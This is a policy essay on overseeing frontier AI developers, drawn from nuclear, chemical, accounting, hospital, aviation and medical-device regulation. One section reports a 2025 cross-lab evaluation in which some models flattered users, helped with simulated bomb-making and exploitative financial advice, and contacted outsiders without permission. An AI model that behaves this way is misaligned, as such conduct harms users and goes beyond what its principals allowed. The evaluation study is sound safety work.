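INPO used most of these levers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Beginning in December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their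 jobs in 1988.

This is good evidence that peers can be severe with one another, but the severity took more than three years to have its full effect, and only the NRC could order the shutdown. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's members knew that if they ignored their peers, they would have to deal with the NRC.

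### Why a better safety record is weak evidence

American nuclear plants have become much safer since 1979 by most measures. They have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the Deepwater Horizon commission reports that their rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission credits INPO with part of the improvement.

Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to the industry's progress, because too much else changed at the same time. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), NEI, the industry's trade body, attributes two decades of progress to the utilities' safety culture, a strong and independent NRC, the NRC's focus on the largest risks, and INPO. Because every operator joined INPO, there are no American plants outside it for comparison. Utilities also had their own reasons to improve after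 Three Mile Island, including the fear of losing a very expensive reactor.

The absence of another meltdown is even less informative. American plants accumulated roughly 3,000 reactor-years of operation from 1980 to 2010. If the true risk had been one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, which most people would consider alarming, there would still have been about a 37% chance of seeing none. A certifier or regulator of frontier AI would have the same difficulty showing that it is effective.

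The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that INPO and the NRC inspected some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Because plants pay dues to a single body rather than fees to a certifier they can replace, no plant can switch to a more lenient reviewer, but the members could together decide to make INPO more lenient.

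### What peer review assumes, and whether AI fits

Supporters of peer review give four reasons why it should work. The people who understand the technology work in the industry; they speak more frankly when the findings are confidential; an accident at one company hurts all the others, so peers have reason to be strict; and professionals care about their standing with one another. All four were at least partly true of nuclear power after 1979.

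Expertise is at least as concentrated in frontier AI as it was in nuclear power, and borrowing it would take little staff time. Suppose six laboratories each receive one review a year from a team of 20, with 13 members on loan from the other laboratories for six weeks. That comes to 6 × 13 × 6 = 468 person-weeks, or about ten full-time employees for the whole industry. The experts' time would be valuable, but the companies could clearly spare it.

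Knowing what the experts should check is harder. Nuclear plants stay where they are and use a few known designs, so what a reviewer learns at one plant usually applies at the next. The Deepwater Horizon commission worried that offshore drilling was too varied and changeable for an exact copy of INPO. Frontier AI changes faster than either. A developer might replace its best model several times between two INPO-style visits, and reviewers have no agreed standard of excellence to apply. INPO didn't have one at first either. It studied what needed inspecting and set up its own inspection process a few years after its founding.

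Candour is a more serious problem. Utilities have traditionally sold electricity in separate areas, so an engineer from Ohio who learned how a plant in Georgia maintained its pumps could hardly use that knowledge to take its customers. An engineer who spends two weeks inside a rival AI laboratory might learn which training methods work, which ones failed, and when the next model is due. Even if she promises not to repeat any of it, she can't forget it when she returns to her own research. The laboratory could reduce the risk by limiting reviews to safeguards and security, but then reviewers couldn't examine how training shapes a model's behaviour. It could instead insist on reviewers who have left their employer for a year or two, but that would make them closer to permanent inspectors than peers.

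Confidentiality also defeats much of the purpose of assurance. Americans who live near a nuclear plant can't see its INPO grade, so they have to rely on the NRC, which inspects the plant separately. If AI laboratories reviewed one another in private and no public body inspected them separately, the public would have only the laboratories' word that the reviews had gone well.

The claim of a shared fate needs the most qualification. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed they would, in one executive's words, "sink or swim together", and the accident did keep the American industry from expanding for three decades. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, adds that they also had a financial reason to believe this, because they realised that federal nuclear liability law in effect made them one another's insurers.

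A serious AI disaster could likewise lead to harsh laws for every developer. But most accidents are smaller, and customers who lose faith in one chatbot can quickly switch to another. Rivals may therefore gain from a competitor's moderate failure, whereas a utility gained nothing from a meltdown at another utility's plant. Weil's proposal to make all developers share the cost of a catastrophe would bring AI closer to the nuclear case.

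Companies can have the wrong incentive even when their fortunes really are linked. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish destroy a resource they all need, but chemical companies that pollute mainly endanger their shared reputation. An industry can protect its reputation by preventing harm or by improving its public relations, and public relations often costs less.

In nuclear power, formal institutions support professional standing. The government licenses reactor operators, and an independent board accredits each plant's training programmes, renews the accreditation every six years, and can put a poor programme on probation. An AI engineer needs no licence and is bound by no common code of practice. If a laboratory dismissed her for skipping a safety test, another could hire her the next week. Reputation still matters in such a small field, and Thomas mentions several prominent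 employees who resigned from laboratories over safety. This suggests that many people in the field have professional standards, but enforcing them by resigning means giving up a job, and it removes a careful person from the laboratory.

### Peer standards without sanctions

The chemical industry tried something closer to what AI developers could set up voluntarily. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the following years showed that Americans blamed chemical companies in general and hardly distinguished between them. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public regards as dangerous or untrustworthy.

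In October 1989 the American industry's trade association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. It contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but set no limits on pollution. One part required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so at the time of King and Lenox's study.

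King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation worked without sanctions. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals with lower legal thresholds for reporting spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

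Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, had famous names or polluted more than their competitors. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen", because a dirty company could display the same badge as a clean one and outsiders stopped pressing it to improve.

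The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too. King and Lenox did not measure accidents, which are a better parallel for the dangers of frontier AI than routine pollution.

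In Australia, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, because each company could enjoy the industry's better reputation while leaving the effort to others. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a more favourable analysis, in which executives of leading companies successfully pressed laggards to adopt the codes. These accounts are compatible, because a company can adopt a code under pressure without polluting any less.

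The industry replaced Responsible Care's old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002). Lenox, reviewing his studies of Responsible Care with colleagues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), was still concerned about bad performers joining for cover and members neglecting their promises. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He concludes that successful schemes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and a credible outside threat, such as government regulation or campaigning groups.

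AI developers also decide for themselves how demanding their frontier AI frameworks will be, so a club of laboratories that had published such frameworks would benefit its least careful member most.

### What AI developers have tried

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published their findings on 27 August. Each company used its own tests for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of users or developers. Each also switched off some of its external safety filters so that the other could test its models without them.

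Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's side of the exchange in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They used a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and another copy of Claude to score them. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. Its general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much too willing to help with misuse. They gave detailed answers to simulated users who wanted to make bombs or plan terrorist attacks, often after a direct request. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 helped a simulated financial adviser move a cautious 68-year-old widow into cryptocurrency and other risky investments that would roughly triple the adviser's fees.

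Anthropic's models had flaws. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and Claude Opus 4 was among those most likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. All models from both companies sometimes tried to expose apparent wrongdoing by contacting outsiders without permission.

OpenAI (2025) published a parallel report on Claude. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI found that Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. In tests designed to provoke scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aims, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models harder to trick into breaking their rules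 than ordinary chat models.

The exchange supports the claim that peers have useful expertise. Designing these tests involves more choices than any single team can explore, as Bowman and colleagues say, and Anthropic learned about weaknesses in its own models from OpenAI's results. The exchange is much weaker evidence that rivals will be candid. Both companies tested models already on sale, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Anthropic could not run tests that required OpenAI's private records of its models' reasoning. Neither company inspected the other's security, unreleased models or decision-making.

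Anthropic also supported a wider comparison in 2025. According to Anthropic, participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose between conflicting principles. However, this was research on competitors' products, not a mutual review that all four companies had agreed to.

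AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members coordinate how they manage risk. Thomas reports that every major frontier laboratory except xAI belonged to it as of April 2026. The Forum has no legal authority, a laboratory can refuse to join, and no government agency supervises it or backs it as the NRC backs INPO.

### Giving the industry body legal force

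Thomas proposes turning the Forum into a self-regulatory organization modelled on FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, set by measures such as computing power or revenue, to join the Forum. Members' fees would fund the Forum, so it could pay market salaries and would not depend on Congress for its budget. Safety researchers on loan from the laboratories would help write the audit rules.

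One attraction is speed, because the Forum could change a minor rule immediately, for example by updating a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. The agency would then have a fixed period to suspend the change. Larger revisions would need public comment and the agency's approval, which Thomas expects to take months. If a model scored above a danger threshold on the biological test, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that released the model without running them could face a fine, suspension of the model or, in an extreme case, a ban on operating.

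This would supply the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. Because membership would be compulsory, a careless laboratory could not gain an advantage over a careful one by staying out. Thomas adds that a single body could do the audits itself, so the government would not have to check certifiers by repeating their tests.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, though, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas wants every member to have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. American securities regulators require a majority of independent directors on such boards. With a dozen companies, that would mean at least 13 independent directors and a board of at least 25. A smaller board would be easier to run, but some companies would have no vote on rules they had to accept and their rivals had helped write.

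### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Suppose six laboratories agree that none of them will release a powerful model until reviewers from the others have approved it. Even if they want to prevent a disaster, they have agreed to let competitors delay one another's products. If they expelled a laboratory for ignoring the reviewers, that laboratory could claim that its rivals had organised a boycott.

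Fear of antitrust claims can weaken a scheme before anybody sues. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish its members. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought that oil executives with similar worries would need assurances before they joined an industry safety body. Nuclear utilities had less to fear because regulation already limited competition between them.

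Thomas proposes a statute, which could give an AI body the same antitrust protection that FINRA has. FINRA can set common standards of conduct for rival firms without exposing them to antitrust liability because Congress created the system in which it works. Thomas would give the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can hand to private bodies.

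Competitors can still collude when their peer review has legal protection from antitrust law. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotations, which kept their profit on each trade high. The industry's self-regulator had not stopped them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later required more outsiders on governing boards. Established AI laboratories might similarly write safety rules that suit themselves and keep newcomers out.

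Thomas thinks this risk is modest because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the expense of complying would deter few competitors. He also expects newcomers and their investors to object during public comment. His answer is fair on the cost of compliance but weaker on delay. A three-month wait for approval could eliminate a new company's only technical advantage, even if the review were free.

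Laboratories can avoid much of the legal risk without a statute if they share test methods and safety findings but leave each company to make its own decision about release. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this in 2025. But under this arrangement, an unfavorable review has no binding consequence.

INPO's practice suggests that peer review can have consequences without competitors imposing them. Reviewers from other companies identify what is wrong, and the NRC decides whether the plant must shut down. King and Lenox similarly argue from the failure of Responsible Care that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose sanctions. For frontier AI, visiting engineers could be required to report serious findings to a public regulator, which would decide whether to delay a release. This should reduce the antitrust problem, because no laboratory would be ordering a rival to wait. But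 laboratories would probably be less candid with reviewers who had to report them, and the regulator would need enough expertise to notice when a rival's criticism was self-interested.

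## What other industries show when one mechanism replaces another

A federal regulator has always backed nuclear operators' peer reviews, so their record can't show how well peer review works alone or whether public inspectors would do better. American accounting allows a fairer comparison, because in 2002 Congress moved the inspection of listed companies' auditors from the profession to a public board, and researchers have since compared the two systems. American hospitals allow another comparison, because they can choose between a private accreditor and a state inspector.

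### How American accountants checked one another

A company listed on an American stock exchange must have an independent firm audit its accounts. From 1977 the profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), ran a programme in which audit firms reviewed one another. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, traces the programme to the accounting scandals of the 1970s, when a congressional subcommittee called for government inspections. It was voluntary at first. The AICPA's members rejected compulsory reviews in one vote and accepted them in another in January 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) threatened to start inspecting firms itself.

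A review took place every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of the firm's working papers to judge its quality control, but they did not redo any audits. The AICPA published their opinion, which was "clean" if they found no significant weakness, "modified" if they found serious ones and "adverse" in the worst cases. A firm could ask the AICPA to assemble a team of reviewers, but more than 90% of firms chose another audit firm instead. The AICPA did not let two firms review each other, in case they traded favours.

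In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a favourable review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron, whose accounts had turned out to be fraudulent.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, and a levy on listed companies pays for it. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. It picks the inspectors, who have left their audit firms, but it reported in 2004 that they had an average of 12 years' experience in the profession. Peer review continues for audits of private companies.

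### Whether peer reviews were informative

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether audit firms' clients learned anything from the firms' peer reviews. They collected 1,001 review opinions from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many listed clients each firm gained and lost over the following year.

| Reviewers' opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms that gained clients | Firms that lost clients |
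|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Significant weaknesses, but no serious ones | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The reviews contained information about firms' quality that clients did not already have. Firms that were about to get a bad opinion had not been losing clients in the year before, and clients reacted only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have audited a company that the SEC later disciplined for misleading accounts.

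Peer reviewers may still have missed a great deal, since only 4% of firms received a modified or adverse opinion. The typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client, so the results mostly describe small firms. Hilary and Lennox's evidence that peer review usually worked also excludes Arthur Andersen, the failure that ended the system, because Andersen's review came out as the Enron scandal was breaking.

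Reviewers were also more lenient towards firms they did not compete with. This may be encouraging for frontier AI, where every plausible reviewer is a competitor. A competitor might exaggerate, but the reviewed firms could dispute the findings in a letter to the AICPA, and none did. The leniency also shows why the choice of reviewer mattered. Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010) found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. Russell and Armitage's survey, summarised by Löhlein, found that almost half of firms had worked on documents before handing them to the reviewer, and a fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer saw.

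### What clients learned from the public board

Lennox and Pittman then compared 1,982 peer reviews with the first 545 PCAOB inspection reports, issued up to the end of 2007. Clients reacted to the peer reviews, much as in the earlier study, but did not measurably react to the inspection reports, even when inspectors had found an accounting error that the auditor missed.

They attribute this to what the PCAOB publishes. An inspection report lists the faults in particular audits but gives the firm no overall grade. The law also keeps criticism of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Quality control was the part of the peer reviews that clients had responded to most. For the largest firms, the early reports did not disclose how many audits the inspectors had examined, so a client reading about 10 faulty audits could not tell whether that was 10 out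 of 20 or 10 out of 200.

The inspectors seem to have trusted the peer reviews enough to use them in deciding which firms to visit first. Of the already peer-reviewed firms they visited in 2004, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% of those they visited in 2005 and none of those they visited later.

Other researchers dispute that clients ignored the inspections. Löhlein cites two studies in which audit firms with bad inspection reports were more likely to lose clients, and another in which the share prices of a firm's clients moved when the firm's inspection report came out. He points out that the studies define a bad report differently, some by the number of faults and others by their severity. An official grade would have left researchers and clients with less to disagree about.

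### Whether inspection improved audits

DeFond (2010), in *How should the auditors be audited?*, replied that inspections can work even when the reports on them are uninformative. The PCAOB aims more to improve audits than to help clients compare auditors. Similarly, a health inspector who makes a restaurant clean its kitchen protects diners even if no grade appears in the window. Lennox and Pittman might not object, since, according to CFO, an earlier version of their paper credited the PCAOB with a "remedial role" that clients could not see in its reports.

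Several findings support DeFond. Almost half of small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2002 and 2004, and those that left were on average worse than those that stayed. After inspections of the four largest firms, their clients reported fewer of the accounting adjustments that managers use to make profits look better. Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of the two systems and concluded that both peer review and inspection were associated with better audits. But the studies of peer review mostly compared reviewed firms with unreviewed ones, while the studies of the PCAOB mostly compared firms before and after an inspection. Because of this difference, the studies do not show which system improved audits more.

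A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 would not show whether public inspection added anything either, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed much else in corporate reporting and Andersen's collapse must have frightened other auditors. *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* partly avoids this problem, because the new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their financial year, their auditor and the inspectors' schedule. If investors trust a company's accounts more, an unexpected profit or loss should move its share price more. Share prices did respond more strongly once a company came under the new regime. This is the best evidence that public inspection added something, although it measures investors' confidence rather than the accuracy of the accounts.

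The sceptics have evidence too. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes how, years after public inspections had begun, auditors increasingly gave clean opinions on internal controls to companies whose accounts contained material errors. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder. Auditors have also complained that many supposed faults are differences of professional judgement. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that when large firms inspect their own work, audit teams can often predict which audits the firm will select and concentrate their effort on those. A public inspector whose choices are predictable might have the same effect.

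According to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in 46% of the Ernst & Young audits they examined in 2022 and in only 5% in 2025. The 2024 figure was 28%, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* quotes the firm as crediting a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a fall as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The PCAOB was under political pressure in 2025, when Congress considered abolishing it, according to *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation*. But Going Concern points out that the board's newest members took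 office too late to influence the 2025 inspections.

Fewer reported weaknesses in peer reviews don't necessarily mean that the work has improved. In accounting, the average favourable review listed about three weaknesses in the early 1980s but only one by the years around Enron, the profession's worst scandal.

PCAOB inspection probably improved audits, and it certainly stopped firms from choosing their own examiners. But Congress also replaced useful published opinions with partly secret reports. An independent inspector doesn't need that secrecy, so frontier AI law could combine the PCAOB's independence with the AICPA's published opinions.

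### Hospitals that choose their inspector

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions. A hospital can prove that it meets them by passing a state inspection, or it can pay a federally approved private accreditor. Most choose accreditation, usually from the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that medical and hospital associations founded in 1951.

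*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. The study covered about 4.2 million Medicare patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery, and adjusted the results for how ill the patients were.

| | Accredited | State-inspected |
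|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The differences in medical patients' readmissions and in ratings were statistically significant, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. The difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet the strict significance threshold that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. Patients also did no better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those accredited by a smaller organisation.

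But hospitals choose their route, and those that choose state inspection tend to be small and rural. Suppose accreditation has no effect, and 10% of patients die at large hospitals and 11% at small ones. If large hospitals treat 80% of the patients in the accredited group and 40% in the state-inspected group, the death rates will be 10.2% and 10.6%, the same as in the study. Selection could equally well hide a real benefit of either route. The study is no reason to pay for accreditation in the hope of saving lives, but it can't show that the two kinds of inspection are equally good.

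Comparing two inspections of the same hospital avoids this problem. Medicare officials send state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals within about two months of the accreditor's visit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined 500 of these double inspections from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission, the accreditor, had missed them at 123 of those, or 78%.

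That comparison treats the state inspectors as correct, and conditions can change in two months. It also counts broken rules rather than harmed patients. Many of the missed deficiencies concerned the building, including fire safety, and a faulty fire door will not affect a hospital's death rate unless there is a fire. This may explain why patients did about as well in accredited hospitals as in others, even though accreditors missed so much.

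The GAO also found that Medicare officials could do little about the Joint Commission, because Congress had written the Commission's authority to approve hospitals into law. The officials had known for years from their own repeat inspections that the Commission missed problems, but they could not withdraw its approval. Congress removed the Commission's statutory authority in 2008.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

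When an accident happens in an industry with delegated checks, an official inquiry can establish who knew what and why the information went no further. The accident cannot show how often such checks fail, because nobody holds inquiries into the checks that work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of airliner before any airline may fly it in the United States. The FAA has long delegated much of this work to the manufacturers' own engineers. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the FAA. From 2009, Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

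The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 traces part of the failure to the delegated engineers. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several of the engineers who represented the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers who replied said they had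 experienced undue pressure. Boeing also had a strong commercial motive to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

Boeing later changed the software so that one activation could move the tail's stabiliser by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities found that information about the software had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not share what they knew with each other.

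The legal mandate was the main mechanism, since no MAX could fly without the FAA's approval. But the officials who approved the plane did not understand what they were approving. Delegation was only partly to blame. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the fleet keep flying, and the second crash followed within five months.

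The case is a better argument against letting a company select and manage the engineers who check its work than against delegation in general, since American airlines became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating most of its certification work. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each engineer who does this checking and forbids companies from interfering with their work.

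### The PIP breast implants

Boeing's own employees checked its work, whereas private companies called notified bodies certify medical devices in the European Union. National governments license these companies, and a manufacturer chooses one from anywhere in the EU and pays its fees. This resembles the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark propose for AI.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. It later began filling most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Its staff hid the silicone when the certifier was due to visit. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude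 Mas, to prison in 2013.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants or the company's business records, which could have shown whether PIP had bought enough approved gel to fill the implants it made.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, because PIP was insolvent. The court ruled that EU law did not generally oblige a certifier to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. A certifier had to take all necessary steps only when it had evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's federal court then rejected her claim, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

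Under this rule, a certifier that didn't look for problems was unlikely to find the evidence that would have obliged it to investigate. The EU has since changed the law to require certifiers to visit without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

In 2000, an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration found at least 11 breaches of good manufacturing practice at PIP's French factory, and the agency sent PIP a warning letter. This shows that one regulator had serious doubts about a factory that a private certifier went on approving for another decade. It does not show that public inspectors are better, because the visit concerned implants filled with salt water and took place before most of the fraud.

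### Conditions that recur

These industries differ in almost everything, but their checks tended to work or fail for the same reasons.

1. **The checker examined the product, not just the paperwork.** Accountants' peer reviewers and TÜV Rheinland relied mainly on documents that the company had prepared. The Gujarat trial worked partly because engineers repeated the pollution readings.

2. **The company could not control the inspection.** Audit firms changed reviewers after a bad opinion, Boeing selected the engineers who checked its designs, and PIP knew when to hide the silicone.

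3. **Bad news reached someone with the power to act.** Engineers at Boeing knew about the dangerous simulator test, and Medicare officials knew that accreditors were missing deficiencies. Information did little good in either case, because the engineers did not pass it on and the officials could not use it.

4. **Somebody checked the checker.** Medicare's repeat inspections exposed failures that the hospitals' death rates concealed. PIP's certifier had no comparable test of its work.

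5. **Outsiders could read the result.** Clients punished audit firms for bad peer reviews because the AICPA published them in a form that was easy to compare.

Public inspectors met the second condition most reliably, because audit firms and state-inspected hospitals cannot dismiss them. But they did not always meet the other conditions. The FAA failed to put together what its own staff knew, and the PCAOB keeps some of its most useful findings secret.

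Good records help with several of these conditions, because an inspector can't examine a decision that nobody wrote down. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI proposal, as a meaningful step forward, but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification.

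### Where frontier AI differs

Researchers had enough audit firms and hospitals to find small differences between groups, but frontier AI has perhaps six leading developers. Suppose a reform halves the chance that a developer fails its annual audit, from 30% to 15%. Expected failures among the six would fall from 1.8 to 0.9 a year, but there would still be about a 39% chance of at least as many failures in the year after the reform as in the year before. Legislators may never have good statistics on whether their system works, so they should build in repeat checks of the kind Medicare uses.

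The PCAOB raised standards partly by leading hundreds of weak audit firms to give up their listed clients, which investors hardly noticed. The small number of frontier AI developers also rules out this approach. If a public inspector drove out one or two of them, a large part of the industry would be gone, so the government would come under pressure to be lenient.

Frontier models change too quickly for inspections as slow as the PCAOB's. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, PCAOB inspectors typically spent five months on fieldwork at a large audit firm, and reports took another eight months on average to appear. An inspection of a developer's practices, such as how it decides that a model is ready for release, would stay useful longer than a test of one model.

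Researchers could judge the other systems by counting bad outcomes, such as hospital deaths and airliner crashes. Audit quality is notoriously hard to measure, but even there researchers can count restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. Frontier AI has no agreed count of harm, so a developer with no reported incidents may be careful, lucky or bad at noticing them.

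The losses from frontier AI could also be far larger. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the MAX, and survived. PIP, a small company, went bankrupt, leaving injured women to sue its certifier. An AI catastrophe could bankrupt both the richest developer and its certifier.

Congress and the EU repaired these systems only after they had failed. Enron's collapse led to the PCAOB, 346 deaths led to the 2020 aviation law, and the PIP scandal led to surprise inspections. Each failure was terrible, but limited enough for legislators to learn from it and try again. If the first serious failure in frontier AI is much larger, legislators may not get a similar chance to correct the design. This is a reason to adopt surprise inspections, independent selection of checkers and repeat checks from the start.

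## What outside assessors can establish about a frontier AI system

Surprise inspections and repeat checks help only if the assessor can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. A licensed certifier, a government official and an engineer from a rival laboratory would all run similar tests and read similar records, so the same limits apply to certification markets, legal mandates and peer review.

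### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1, the lowest of their "AI Assurance Levels", the auditor tests one system and accepts most of what the company reports about it. At AAL-4, the highest, the auditor considers that the company may be actively trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it can support | What it could miss |
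|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its own release rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
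| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Any system, decision or model, including the weights, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced visits | The company is complying, even if it would cheat given the chance | Entirely new methods of evasion |

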